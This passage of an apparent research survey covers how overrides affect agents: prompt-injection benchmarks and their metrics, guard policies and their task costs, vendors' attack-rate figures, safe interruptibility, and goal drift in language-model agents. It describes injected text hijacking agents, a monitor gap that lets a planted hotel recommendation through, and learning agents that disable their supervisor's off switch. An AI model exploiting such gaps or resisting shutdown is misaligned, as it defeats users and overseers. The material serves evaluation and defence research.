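| | Substitute, steered | 84.7% | 15.4% |
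| Gemma-3-12B | Original, unsteered | 73.2% | 10.9% |
| | Original, steered | 82.0% | 35.0% |
| | Substitute, steered | 84.1% | 12.9% |

Steering the original Gemma-3-4B raised corrigibility by less than 3 points and harmful compliance by 31 points. The substitute removed most of the increase in harmful compliance with almost no loss of corrigibility. Yu and colleagues also tried two other steering methods, and the substitute clearly reduced harmful compliance in every case except one method on Llama-3.1-8B.

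Even without a steering vector, the substitute raised Gemma-3-12B's corrigibility from 73.2% to 78.2%, nearly half of the total gain in the table. An evaluator who compared the steered substitute only with the unsteered substitute would miss this gain.

The researchers' averaging method also affects the figures. They grouped the 1,073 requests into 481 clusters with similar aims and weighted each cluster equally. By this method, harmful compliance on Gemma-3-4B fell from 42.5% to 14.4%. Their published results imply a fall from 38.1% to 8.3% if each request is weighted equally instead, which supports the same conclusion. In the one unclear case on Llama-3.1-8B, however, the substitute reduced compliance by 0.9 points when clusters were weighted equally but increased it by 0.2 points when requests were. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction includes zero, so there may have been no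 real change.

The nearly constant corrigibility score on Gemma-3-4B also combines changes in both directions. On questions about becoming less helpful, honest and harmless, the score rose from 61.3% for the steered original to 65.2% for the steered substitute. It fell on the other three groups of questions. The largest drop, from 45.1% to 35.9%, was on a group of only 24 questions about having the model's goals changed. The steered substitute scored lower on these questions than the original model did without steering (39.5%).

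## How is loss measured when hostile text redirects a language-model agent?

Activation steering requires access to a network's internals, but an attacker can sometimes redirect a language model with text alone. An agent reads web pages, emails and files that other people wrote, and it receives them in the same form as the user's request. In prompt injection, someone plants text in this material that the model takes as an instruction, which then competes with the user's task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes prompt injection as "far from a solved problem" in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*.

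The user's request is the original objective here, and the planted text is the overriding controller. The original policy is what the agent would do with the same request if the material it read contained no planted text.

### Three standard measures

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, introduced measures that later studies have built on. Their test environment simulates office software, Slack messaging, travel booking and online banking. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 629 attacked cases, each of which pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, such as sending the attacker money. After each run, code checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge, because text that hijacks the agent could hijack the judge too. They report:

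- **Benign utility:** the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack:** the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task "without any adversarial side effects".
- **Targeted attack success rate:** the share of attacked cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

If a completed task earns a reward of 1, the first measure minus the second is a reward loss. This loss was 10 to 25 percentage points for most of the 2024 models. Less capable models tended to have lower attack success rates, probably because they often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it, so a low rate can reflect incompetence.

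The subtraction can also mislead because the two averages cover different mixes of tasks. AgentDojo tests each user task alone when there is no attack, but under attack it pairs the task with every attacker goal in the same application. In the 2024 version, banking made up 16% of the user tasks and 23% of the attacked cases. *Render Before Reading* (2026) avoids this mismatch by comparing each attacked case with the same case after the planted text is deleted.

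Small samples also make loss hard to measure. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, success at one task involving files was 50.0% without an attack and 60.1% with one. The planted text probably didn't help. The 50.0% figure covers only 18 models and equals exactly 9 out of 18, which would fit a single run per model without an attack. Chance could easily produce a 10-point gap in a sample that small.

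### Four possible outcomes

Each attacked run has one of four outcomes:

| | Agent achieves attacker's goal | Agent doesn't achieve attacker's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent completes user's task** | Both | Task only |
| **Agent doesn't complete user's task** | Attack only | Neither |

Averages can hide how the runs divide among these cells. Here are invented counts for three agents, with 100 attacked runs each:

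| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Task only | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Attack only | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Neither | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| All runs with user's task completed | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| All runs with attacker's goal achieved | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A and B have the same two totals, but their users would have different experiences. Whenever A follows the attacker, it also finishes the user's task, so the user may never notice the attack. B abandons the user's task every time it follows the attacker. When the agents ignore the attacker, B completes 60 of 70 user tasks, compared with 30 of 70 for A.

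If U is the share of runs with the user's task completed and S is the share with the attacker's goal achieved, the share with both can be anywhere in this range:

max(0, U + S − 1) ≤ both ≤ min(U, S)

For U = 0.6 and S = 0.3, that is anything from 0 to 0.3.

AgentDojo's utility under attack counts a run as a success only if the agent completes the user's task without adversarial side effects. If the attacker's goal is the only such effect, A scores 30% and B scores 60%. C has the same score and attack success rate as A but, unlike A, never completes the user's task when it follows the attacker. To tell all three apart, an evaluator has to publish the number of runs for each of the four combinations of user task completed or not and attacker's goal achieved or not.

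When an agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's, it has preserved its objective if the evaluator counts completed user tasks, but it has been hijacked if the evaluator counts achieved attacker goals. Papers score such cases differently, sometimes under the same metric name. *Learning to Inject* (2026) gives them full marks for "utility under attack", while AgentDojo would count them as failures. In *One Skill, Two Masters* (2026), an attack succeeds only if the agent does both tasks in the same trial. By that definition, B's attack success rate would be 0%, even though it obeys the attacker in 30 runs out of 100. The paper therefore tracks harmful effects separately.

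Runs in which the attack succeeds and the agent still completes the user's task are common. *SkillHarm* (2026) gives the four-way count for six agents under two kinds of attack. Among successful attacks, the agent also completed the user's task 48.1% of the time for one kind and 37.9% for the other. On one test set in *One Skill, Two Masters*, the attacks changed user-task completion by less than four percentage points, so an evaluator who measured only the loss on the user's task would have concluded that the attacks had very little effect.

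The delivery robot's wide swing is an example of this type of run. Suppose a language model drives the robot, and someone who wants the vase broken leaves a note at the junction that makes the robot swing wide. The reward loss is still 0. The attack success rate is 100%, but the note adds only 80 percentage points to the robot's usual 20% risk of breaking the vase. Evaluators can measure that usual risk by checking how often the robot breaks the vase in runs without the note.

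The two tasks are harder to separate when the attacker wants to influence a decision within the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues mention a hotel listing with planted text that makes the agent always recommend that hotel. The user asked for a recommendation and got one, so a crude check would count the task as complete. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) addresses such attacks by giving each case its own criteria for the user's task and a separate definition of the unauthorised change. Human annotators agreed with 97.2% of the automatic scores they checked.

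### What protective rules cost

A guard can refuse a hijacked agent's actions, and so becomes a second overriding controller. Like the safety filters on drones, it will sometimes refuse harmless actions. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured the loss from such refusals on AgentDojo, with the older model GPT-4o as the agent. Their monitor runs outside the model and checks each proposed action against written rules before the action takes effect.

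Researchers have compared two sets of rules for language-model agents. An information-flow policy blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content, and stops confidential data from going to unauthorised recipients. A provenance policy checks where the details of an action came from and whether the user asked for that kind of action. If the user asked for a payment and named the account, the provenance policy allows the payment even after the agent has read an untrusted page. It blocks the payment if the account number appears only on that page.

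The researchers also tested a tool filter, in which a language model decides from the user's request which tools the agent may use. In all the results below, the system repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results:

| Added protection | Task success, no attack | Task success under attack | Attack success | Attack success, excluding fully blocked attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
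| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Here "task success under attack" counts every completed user task, whether or not the attack also succeeded. Both policies score slightly higher under attack than without one, possibly because the mix of tasks is different.

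The provenance policy preserved nearly twice as much task success as the information-flow policy, with about the same protection. It still lowered task success by 21.2 points in runs without an attack, compared with no added protection. It refused at least one action in 151 of those 485 runs, and the agent completed the task in only 36 of the 151. The information-flow policy refused at least one action in 287 runs without an attack, and the agent completed the task in 10 of them.

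Whether the protection justifies the lost tasks depends partly on how often attacks happen. If 1 run in 100 contains an attack, these figures imply that over 10,000 runs the provenance policy would lose about 2,100 user tasks and prevent about 14 successful attacks, or roughly 150 lost tasks per attack prevented. The tool filter would lose about 90 per attack prevented. Such losses may be acceptable if an attack empties a bank account, but not if it posts a silly message.

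The last two columns differ because AgentDojo scores one of the Slack goals by what the agent tries to do, even if the monitor stops it. An evaluator measuring harm should exclude these blocked attempts, but one measuring whether the planted text redirected the agent should include them, because the agent had already turned to the attacker's goal when the monitor stepped in. Under the provenance policy, the attack still succeeded in 10 of 4,745 runs. All 10 involved a goal that required only that the agent recommend the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which the monitor doesn't check because it checks only actions.

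Rules can also improve task success. Palumbo and colleagues used the same monitor on simulated airline customer service, where success depends on following the airline's rules. Average success across three newer models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one of the three did slightly worse. The monitor returns a reason with each action it blocks, so the agent can correct the mistake and try again.

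### Matched sessions with newer models

In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) ran GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 24 AgentDojo tasks, either without a guard or with one of two guards, ACL or HCP. The guards had different designs but enforced the same permissions. An agent could read anything but make only the changes that appear in the benchmark's own solution to the task.

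DeepSeek achieved the attacker's goal in 4 unguarded sessions, and the guards blocked every call it made towards such a goal. GPT-6.1 Sol saw the planted text in 141 of 144 sessions and never acted on it, so the guards had no attacks to stop and could only get in its way. These are the changes in its task success, averaged over tasks:

| Condition | Guard | Change in share of successes | 95% interval | Tasks affected |
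| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No planted text | ACL | −0.13 | −0.25 to 0.00 | 3 of 24 |
| No planted text | HCP | −0.08 | −0.21 to 0.00 | 2 of 24 |
| Planted text | ACL | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.04 | 3 of 24 |
| Planted text | HCP | −0.08 | −0.19 to 0.00 | 3 of 24 |

Every interval includes zero, so this experiment alone can't establish that the guards reduced task success. Liu also counts 13 sessions, 9 of them with GPT-6.1 Sol, in which the agent completed the task directly but not under guard. That count seems to cover only sessions in which a guard refused a call unrelated to the attack. It can't include every loss, because GPT-6.1 Sol completed 54 of 72 sessions directly, 49 under ACL and 48 under HCP, a net loss of 11 across the two guards.

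A follow-up with three other models and 24 new tasks supports the same conclusion. Without planted text, the agents completed 68 of 69 sessions with no guard, 60 of 68 under ACL and 59 of 67 under HCP, so completion fell by about 10 percentage points under each guard. When Liu planted text, none of these models tried to achieve the attacker's goal, with or without a guard.

Of the 241 changes the guards refused across both experiments, 219 differed from the benchmark's solution in substance, not just in formatting, and only 1 was clearly equivalent. Some of the 219 may still have been acceptable to the user, since a task can have more than one good solution. Real guards have to work without a known solution, so their rules may fit the user's task less well than Liu's did.

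### Published attack rates for current models

Developers often publish results from a test by the security company Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The chance was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios.

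Gray Swan has since launched its own public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figure for its newer GPT-6 Sol, 97.13% robustness to instructions in outside content. All these numbers come from developers or from Gray Swan, a private company, rather than from a government institute.

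Attacks succeed far more often when the attacker can make more attempts. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Some cases must therefore be much harder to attack than others, so a single-attempt rate is not a reliable guide to the rate for many attempts.

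These headline comparisons rank models only by attack rate and don't report user-task success. Academic benchmarks such as *INFUSE* publish both, but *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found a lack of universally comparable measures beyond attack success.

Without the rate at which the agent completes the user's task, readers can't tell a robust agent from one that does very little. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) notes that blanket refusal can lower the attack success rate while failing the user. Similarly, in *Render Before Reading*, no attack succeeded in the reported trials under the default instructions, but the agent often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers added instructions to act more autonomously, to test the agent's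 resistance to attack instead of its reluctance to act.

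## Does the agent return to its objective when the override ends?

When the operator stops imposing the detour, the delivery robot immediately returns to its 4-step route. The override temporarily blocked its objective but did not change its policy. After a month of forced detours, a robot that learns as it drives might keep taking the detour even without an operator, which would mean that the override had changed something in the robot. Both robots behave the same way while the operator is in charge, so an evaluator has to watch what they do afterwards.

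### Measuring before, during and after

The basic test measures the same quantity three times. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks before the override, 60% during it and 75% afterwards. The share of the lost performance that has returned is

recovered share = (after − during) / (before − during) = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5

Other things could explain the missing 15 points, so they don't show that the override destroyed half of the agent's objective. The agent may have to start from a worse state. If the operator hands back control in the dead-end room, the robot can't deliver anything, even with its objective intact. The agent's memory may also be out of date, as with Conrad and colleagues' drones, which collided slightly more often when they carried over the memory of an interrupted flight. The tasks may have become harder. Chance may also contribute, since with 100 runs in each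 phase, the 95% interval for the recovered share is about 0.16 to 0.84.

If an agent's success rate falls from 90% before an override to 75% after it, an evaluator can look for the cause by putting a fresh copy of the original agent into the states where the override ended. If the copy succeeds 85% of the time, worse states and harder tasks account for 5 of the 15 lost points, and a change in the agent accounts for the other 10. Giving the released agent the copy's memory then shows how much of the 10 is due to memory. The rest comes from what the agent learned, but that could still be a loss of skill rather than a new goal. Failed runs can help distinguish the two, because a robot that has lost skill takes wrong turns on the way to the right address, while one with a new goal reliably goes to the wrong address.

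A full recovery can be misleading as well. If the robot has learned to avoid the operator by using the 5-step side corridor, it delivers every parcel before and after the override, so only the extra step shows that its policy has changed. If a learning agent needs 1,000 runs to get back to 90%, the override did change it, and it has probably relearned its old behaviour.

### Agents that learn while someone overrides them

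Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. The robot now has more reason to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important. Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is not a simple fix, because it is likely to introduce its own bias.

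Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. They write the executed policy as

π̇(a | s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

Here I(s) is the chance that state s triggers an interruption, π_INT is the policy the agent follows during an interruption, and θ is the chance that a triggered interruption takes effect. The agent is safely interruptible if its own policy π eventually does as well as the best uninterrupted policy would from the same situations, even as θ rises to 1.

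During training, θ has to stay below 1, which means the stop button must sometimes fail. Otherwise, the agent might never learn what its own choice would have led to. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the chance of failure after n visits to a state is c/√n. With c = 1, the button fails one time in ten at the hundredth visit and one time in a hundred at the ten-thousandth. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration.

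An agent that maximizes its reward under the interruptions may not meet the definition. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, or 1 at every step by following a route through a second place. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the total discounted rewards are 1.8 and 2. Interruptions happen only in the second place, and the agent loses the reward for each interrupted step. If they happen at least half the time, the route's total is at most 1.75, so the agent stays where it is. It continues to stay there after the interruptions end, earning 0.9 per step when it could earn 1.

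### Which algorithms adapt to the override

Langlois and Everitt extended this work to overrides that can depend on the agent's whole policy, using their modified-action model. They compared several learning algorithms, most of which keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) and update it after every step:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (R + γ × next value − old Q(s, a))

Here α is the learning rate, and "next value" is an estimate of the reward the agent will receive from the next state onwards. The algorithms differ in how they calculate this estimate, which determines what they learn from an override.

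Suppose the delivery robot is still learning, and an operator diverts it into the dead-end room 95% of the times it reaches the junction. Its own route returns 6 and the diversion returns −4, so going to the junction returns −3.5 on average, while the side corridor returns 5.

| Algorithm | Next value | Estimated return through the junction | Route it learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Highest Q in the next state | 6 | Junction |
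| Virtual Sarsa | Q of an action drawn from the agent's own policy | 6 | Junction |
| Empirical Sarsa | Q of the action that takes place | −3.5 | Side corridor |
| Direct reward maximisation | None: it compares the total returns of whole policies | −3.5 | Side corridor |

If the operator leaves, robots trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa immediately get a return of 6. Robots trained with the other two algorithms keep taking the side corridor for a return of 5, at least until they try the junction again.

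Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be optimal if nobody modified any actions. An agent that maximises reward directly instead seeks the policy that is optimal under the override. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but chooses its current action as if nobody will change it. It may also never converge, because its equations have no solution for some overrides.

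Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns about the policy it follows, but it still ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. This is a counterexample to other researchers' suggestion that the important difference is between on-policy algorithms and off-policy ones, which can learn about one policy while following another.

The convergence proofs assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An operator who diverts the robot every time breaks this assumption, because the robot never sees what reward its own route would have earned. Even an agent that regularly picks random actions may not explore enough, since the override can replace those actions too.

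A small experiment by Langlois and Everitt separates adapting to future overrides from adapting to the current one. The agent makes a single choice among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and the override favours whichever actions the agent's policy makes least likely. The last column below is the return that each learned policy would earn without the override, calculated from its action probabilities:

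| Algorithm | Probability of the actions worth 1, 0 and −1 | Return under the override | Return once the override ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | −0.46 | 1.00 |
| Evolution strategy (direct reward maximisation) | 0.02, 0.33, 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.63 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51, 0.49, 0.00 | −0.54 | 0.51 |

The evolution strategy does best of the algorithms under the override because it learns to propose the opposite of what it needs, but it does worst if the override suddenly stops. An evaluator who compared the algorithms only during the override would miss this weakness.

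REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm like PPO, behaves differently from every algorithm the proofs cover, and Langlois and Everitt leave a precise explanation to future work. Their theorems are therefore a weak guide to agents that learn by policy gradients. The proofs also cover only agents that store a separate estimate for every state and action, which a large neural network can't do.

### The off switch and the whisky

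Whether an agent should adapt to an override depends on the kind of override. Langlois and Everitt tested this in two small grid worlds where the agent has to reach a goal square. In the first, the agent passes a square where a supervisor has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the run. The agent can prevent this by first going to a button that disables the supervisor's off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky is on the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time, which tends to lead the agent away from the goal.

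A well-behaved agent would leave the off switch alone and avoid the whisky. No tested algorithm did both:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The supervisor and the whisky both replace the agent's actions, so an algorithm avoids both if it takes replacements into account and otherwise avoids neither. Virtual Sarsa's result in the off-switch world is less certain than the others because individual training runs switched between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute the switching to a fixed learning rate.

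They point out that a designer can get the right behaviour in both worlds by choosing which action to record. If Q-learning receives the executed action, it learns nothing about the replacement. If it receives the proposed action, it treats the replacement as part of how the world responds, and the agent learns to avoid whatever causes it. The designer could therefore record the executed action for the off switch and the proposed action for the whisky. This requires the override to depend only on the state and what the policy proposes there, and the designer to know in advance which overrides the agent should avoid.

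### Removing a filter that was there throughout training

If a safety filter runs from the start of training, the agent has no earlier unfiltered behaviour to return to. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained this way can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints, as long as the same filter keeps running afterwards. *FAITH* (2026) also keeps the filter on after training, and is designed to benefit from this because the policy can adapt to the interventions.

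In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a filter while training four-legged robots to play a game in which each robot tries to reach the other's end of a field. With the filter still on, the robots won 76.5% of simulated matches against policies from eight competing methods and avoided safety violations in 90.0%.

Wu and colleagues also added the filter to four kinds of policy that had trained without one. The share of matches without a violation rose by up to 22.4 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7.4 points. In a second game with an attacker and a defender, three of the four kinds won less often with the filter, and the best of them fell from 68.1% to 46.0%. Wu and colleagues explain that the filter kept interrupting these policies because they kept proposing unsafe moves. A policy may therefore perform badly under an override mainly because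 it did not train with one.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) used a safety filter while training simulated robots to reach their goals without hitting obstacles or each other. When they removed the filter after training, robots trained with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, collided in 98% of episodes.

During training, when a robot proposed driving into an obstacle, the filter steered it around and the robot carried on towards its goal. SAC credited the good outcome to the dangerous proposal, much as Q-learning would if it recorded proposed actions. The filter also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so they had no practice at escaping from them. A 98% collision rate therefore doesn't show that the robots' goal had changed, since they may still have been heading for the right place without having learned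 how to get there safely.

Gadipudi and colleagues' method addresses both problems. It learns only from the safe actions the robots carried out, and it trains the policy to copy the filter's corrections in artificial near-collision states. Without the filter, policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, and at least 93.4% of the robots reached their goals in every setting. Policies that observed the whole scene had collisions in up to 8.3% of episodes. CBF-RL, an earlier method for running without the filter, had collision rates of up to 44.0% with local sensing and 67.3% when policies observed the whole scene.

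Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small errors don't build up for robots that control their velocity directly. The filter limits a robot's speed towards an obstacle to α times its distance from a safety margin. If the policy never exceeds that limit by more than ν, the robot never goes more than ν/α into the margin. With ν = 0.05 metres per second and α = 1 per second, that is 5 centimetres, so a margin of 10 centimetres would prevent every collision. The guarantee holds only if the policy stays within ν of the limit in every state the robot reaches without the filter.

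### Language-model agents and their own history

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works on a task, so it doesn't learn from an override the way a Q-learning robot does. But its earlier actions stay in its context, the text it reads before choosing the next action, and can influence what it does after the override ends.

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated investment fund. The model's instructions gave it the goal of minimising the portfolio's carbon emissions, but required it to maximise profit first, until the fund held $5 billion, and then to switch to low-emission stocks and sell the high-emission ones. The model had to check for itself when the fund reached that amount, so the temporary goal works like an override whose end the agent has to notice.

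The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps, each representing a quarter of a year. The longest took about 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. The researchers then watched the model for 10 more steps and compared it with a baseline run that had no profit phase:

drift through action = low-emission share of spending in the baseline − the same share after the profit phase

drift through inaction = high-emission share of the final portfolio − the same share in the baseline

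If the low-emission share of spending was 80% in the baseline and 60% after the profit phase, drift through action is 0.2. Arike and colleagues counted negative differences as 0 before averaging over 20 runs, so random variation can only raise the average.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not drift through action in any of 240 runs, and it drifted slightly through inaction only in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku invested its new money almost perfectly but kept more and more of its old stocks as the profit phase got longer. In general, the models drifted more through inaction than through action. All 20 runs at each length continued from the same recorded profit phase, so they are weaker evidence about other possible histories than 20 independent runs would be.

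The results suggest that the models drifted because they were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of replies. The distance between the original instruction and the later decisions doesn't seem to be the main cause, because drift was much lower in most cases when they replaced the profit phase with a single meaningless message of the same length.

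In tests without a change of goal, the model was given a profit goal and then received messages urging it to consider the environment. Drift scores reached 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated the goal, but were much lower when the instructions told the model more forcefully to pursue only that goal. Most models still drifted in the tests with a profit phase, even though all of those tests used similarly forceful instructions.

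### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They measured drift from the current portfolio:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investment − misaligned investment) / total budget

A portfolio with 70% in aligned stocks and 30% in misaligned ones scores 0.3. The score can return to 0 if the model corrects the portfolio, so it is well suited to measuring recovery.

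When given a profit goal and pressured for 30 steps to cut emissions, the newer models scored close to 0 for drift. Each model then continued for 10 steps from the history of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally increased the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually recognised the right goal but struggled to follow it.

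Recovery was harder when GPT-4o mini's history included a change of goal. It had pursued low emissions for 32 steps and then failed to switch properly to profit over the next 10. Of the newer models, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of 0 within 10 steps of taking over. Most of the others spent new money on profitable stocks but didn't sell the stocks they already held.

Menon and colleagues count the unsold stocks as drift because the instructions required the model to use the whole budget. But after the simpler takeover, GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only if the instructions made clear that the budget included stocks it already held. Some apparent drift may therefore come from the model misunderstanding the task.

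A model's own history can have the same effect as another model's. In a separate test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in its original instructions to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude reliably switched to low emissions.

Resistance to conflicting instructions, which matters for prompt injection, predicted recovery poorly. When a user message contradicted the system's goal, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always kept to the system's goal, and Qwen3-235B did so next most often. But Qwen3-235B was among the worst at recovering from an inherited history. The standard Gemini model usually obeyed the user's message, yet it switched goals easily when the researchers edited its original instructions.

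Recovery also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

In the investment test, an evaluator could separate the effect of the history from the effect of the portfolio by starting a new session with the same instructions and stocks but no record of earlier decisions. If the model then sells the old stocks, its history was keeping it from selling them. If it keeps them, it has probably misread the instructions or can't work out how to rearrange the portfolio.

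## Which measures separate useful redirection from harmful divergence?

To judge the delivery robot's overrides, someone has to decide how many points to deduct for a broken vase. Suppose the designers share the operator's reward from the STARC example, which is R minus 20 points for each broken vase.

| Run | Overridden actions | Return under R | Risk to the vase | Value to the designers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
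| Robot's own route | 0 | 6 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Detour | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Diversion | 1 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Wide swing | 1 | 6 | 1 | −14 |

The detour is a useful redirection because it is worth 2 points more than the robot's own route. The diversion is worth 6 points less and the wide swing 16 points less, so both are harmful divergences.

None of the three middle columns ranks the overrides correctly on its own. Each override changes one action, so counting overridden actions doesn't distinguish them. The wide swing has the highest return, although the designers like it least. Breakage risk is the same for the detour and the diversion, although only the detour delivers the parcel. Return and breakage risk together give the right order, but only after someone decides how many points a vase is worth, which the robot's log doesn't record.

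### Rescues and disruptions

Many tasks either succeed or fail, which makes the comparison simpler. Let s be the share of runs in which the agent would succeed alone. The rescue rate r is the share of runs bound to fail that the override saves, and the disruption rate d is the share of runs bound to succeed that it ruins. Out of all runs, the override turns (1 − s)r from failures into successes and sd from successes into failures. The success rate therefore changes by

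net effect = (1 − s)r − sd

Suppose an override rescues 30% of the runs that would have failed (r = 0.3) and ruins 10% of those that would have succeeded (d = 0.1). For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the net change in success rate is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.02. For one that succeeds 40% of the time, it is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.1 = +0.14. The override hurts the better agent because that agent has fewer failures to rescue and more successes to ruin. At these rates, the override helps any agent that succeeds less than r/(r + d) = 75% of the time.

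The net effect of an override doesn't show how many runs it saved and how many it ruined. If the success rate falls from 80% to 78%, the override could have saved 6 runs in 100 and ruined 8, or saved none and ruined 2. In the first case, a more selective override could raise the success rate by up to 6 points over running without one. In the second, it could at best match running without one, so the override should be switched off. To tell the cases apart, an evaluator needs the outcome of each run both with and without the override.

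### An accurate critic that made agents worse

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compared such pairs for language-model agents. A small model, the critic, read the agent's steps and estimated the probability that the task would fail. If the estimate was above 60%, the system intervened by either undoing the agent's last action and letting it try again, or keeping the action and adding a warning. On tasks it had not trained on, the critic gave a step from a failing run a higher probability of failure than a step from a successful run about 94% of the time.

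The researchers tried both kinds of intervention, with and without recalibrating the critic's probabilities. These are the success rates without the critic and with the best of the four versions. HotpotQA tests question answering, GAIA tests general assistant work such as web research, and ALFWorld tests simulated household tasks:

| Agent | HotpotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
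| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.0% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Even the best version never improved performance on the first two tests, and it severely hurt MiniMax-M2.1's performance. The gains on ALFWorld were small, and only Qwen-3-8B's was statistically significant.

In every ruined run that Vasudev and colleagues analysed, the agent would have been right within its first two steps. In one example, the agent immediately identified which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* was in *Scream 2*. The critic interrupted, so the agent started a search, which triggered another interruption, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer on 46.1% of HotpotQA tasks with the critic, compared with 3.3% without it.

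Better prediction of which runs would fail would have helped only a little. Intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success on HotpotQA by 4.0 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the agent. Letting the agent finish the task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 6.7 to 11.0 points. Perfect selection isn't possible in practice, but choosing between finished answers doesn't disrupt the agent's work.

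Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on 50 to 100 tasks before switching on a critic. If p = 1 − s is the agent's failure rate, their criterion for going ahead is

p > d / (r + d)

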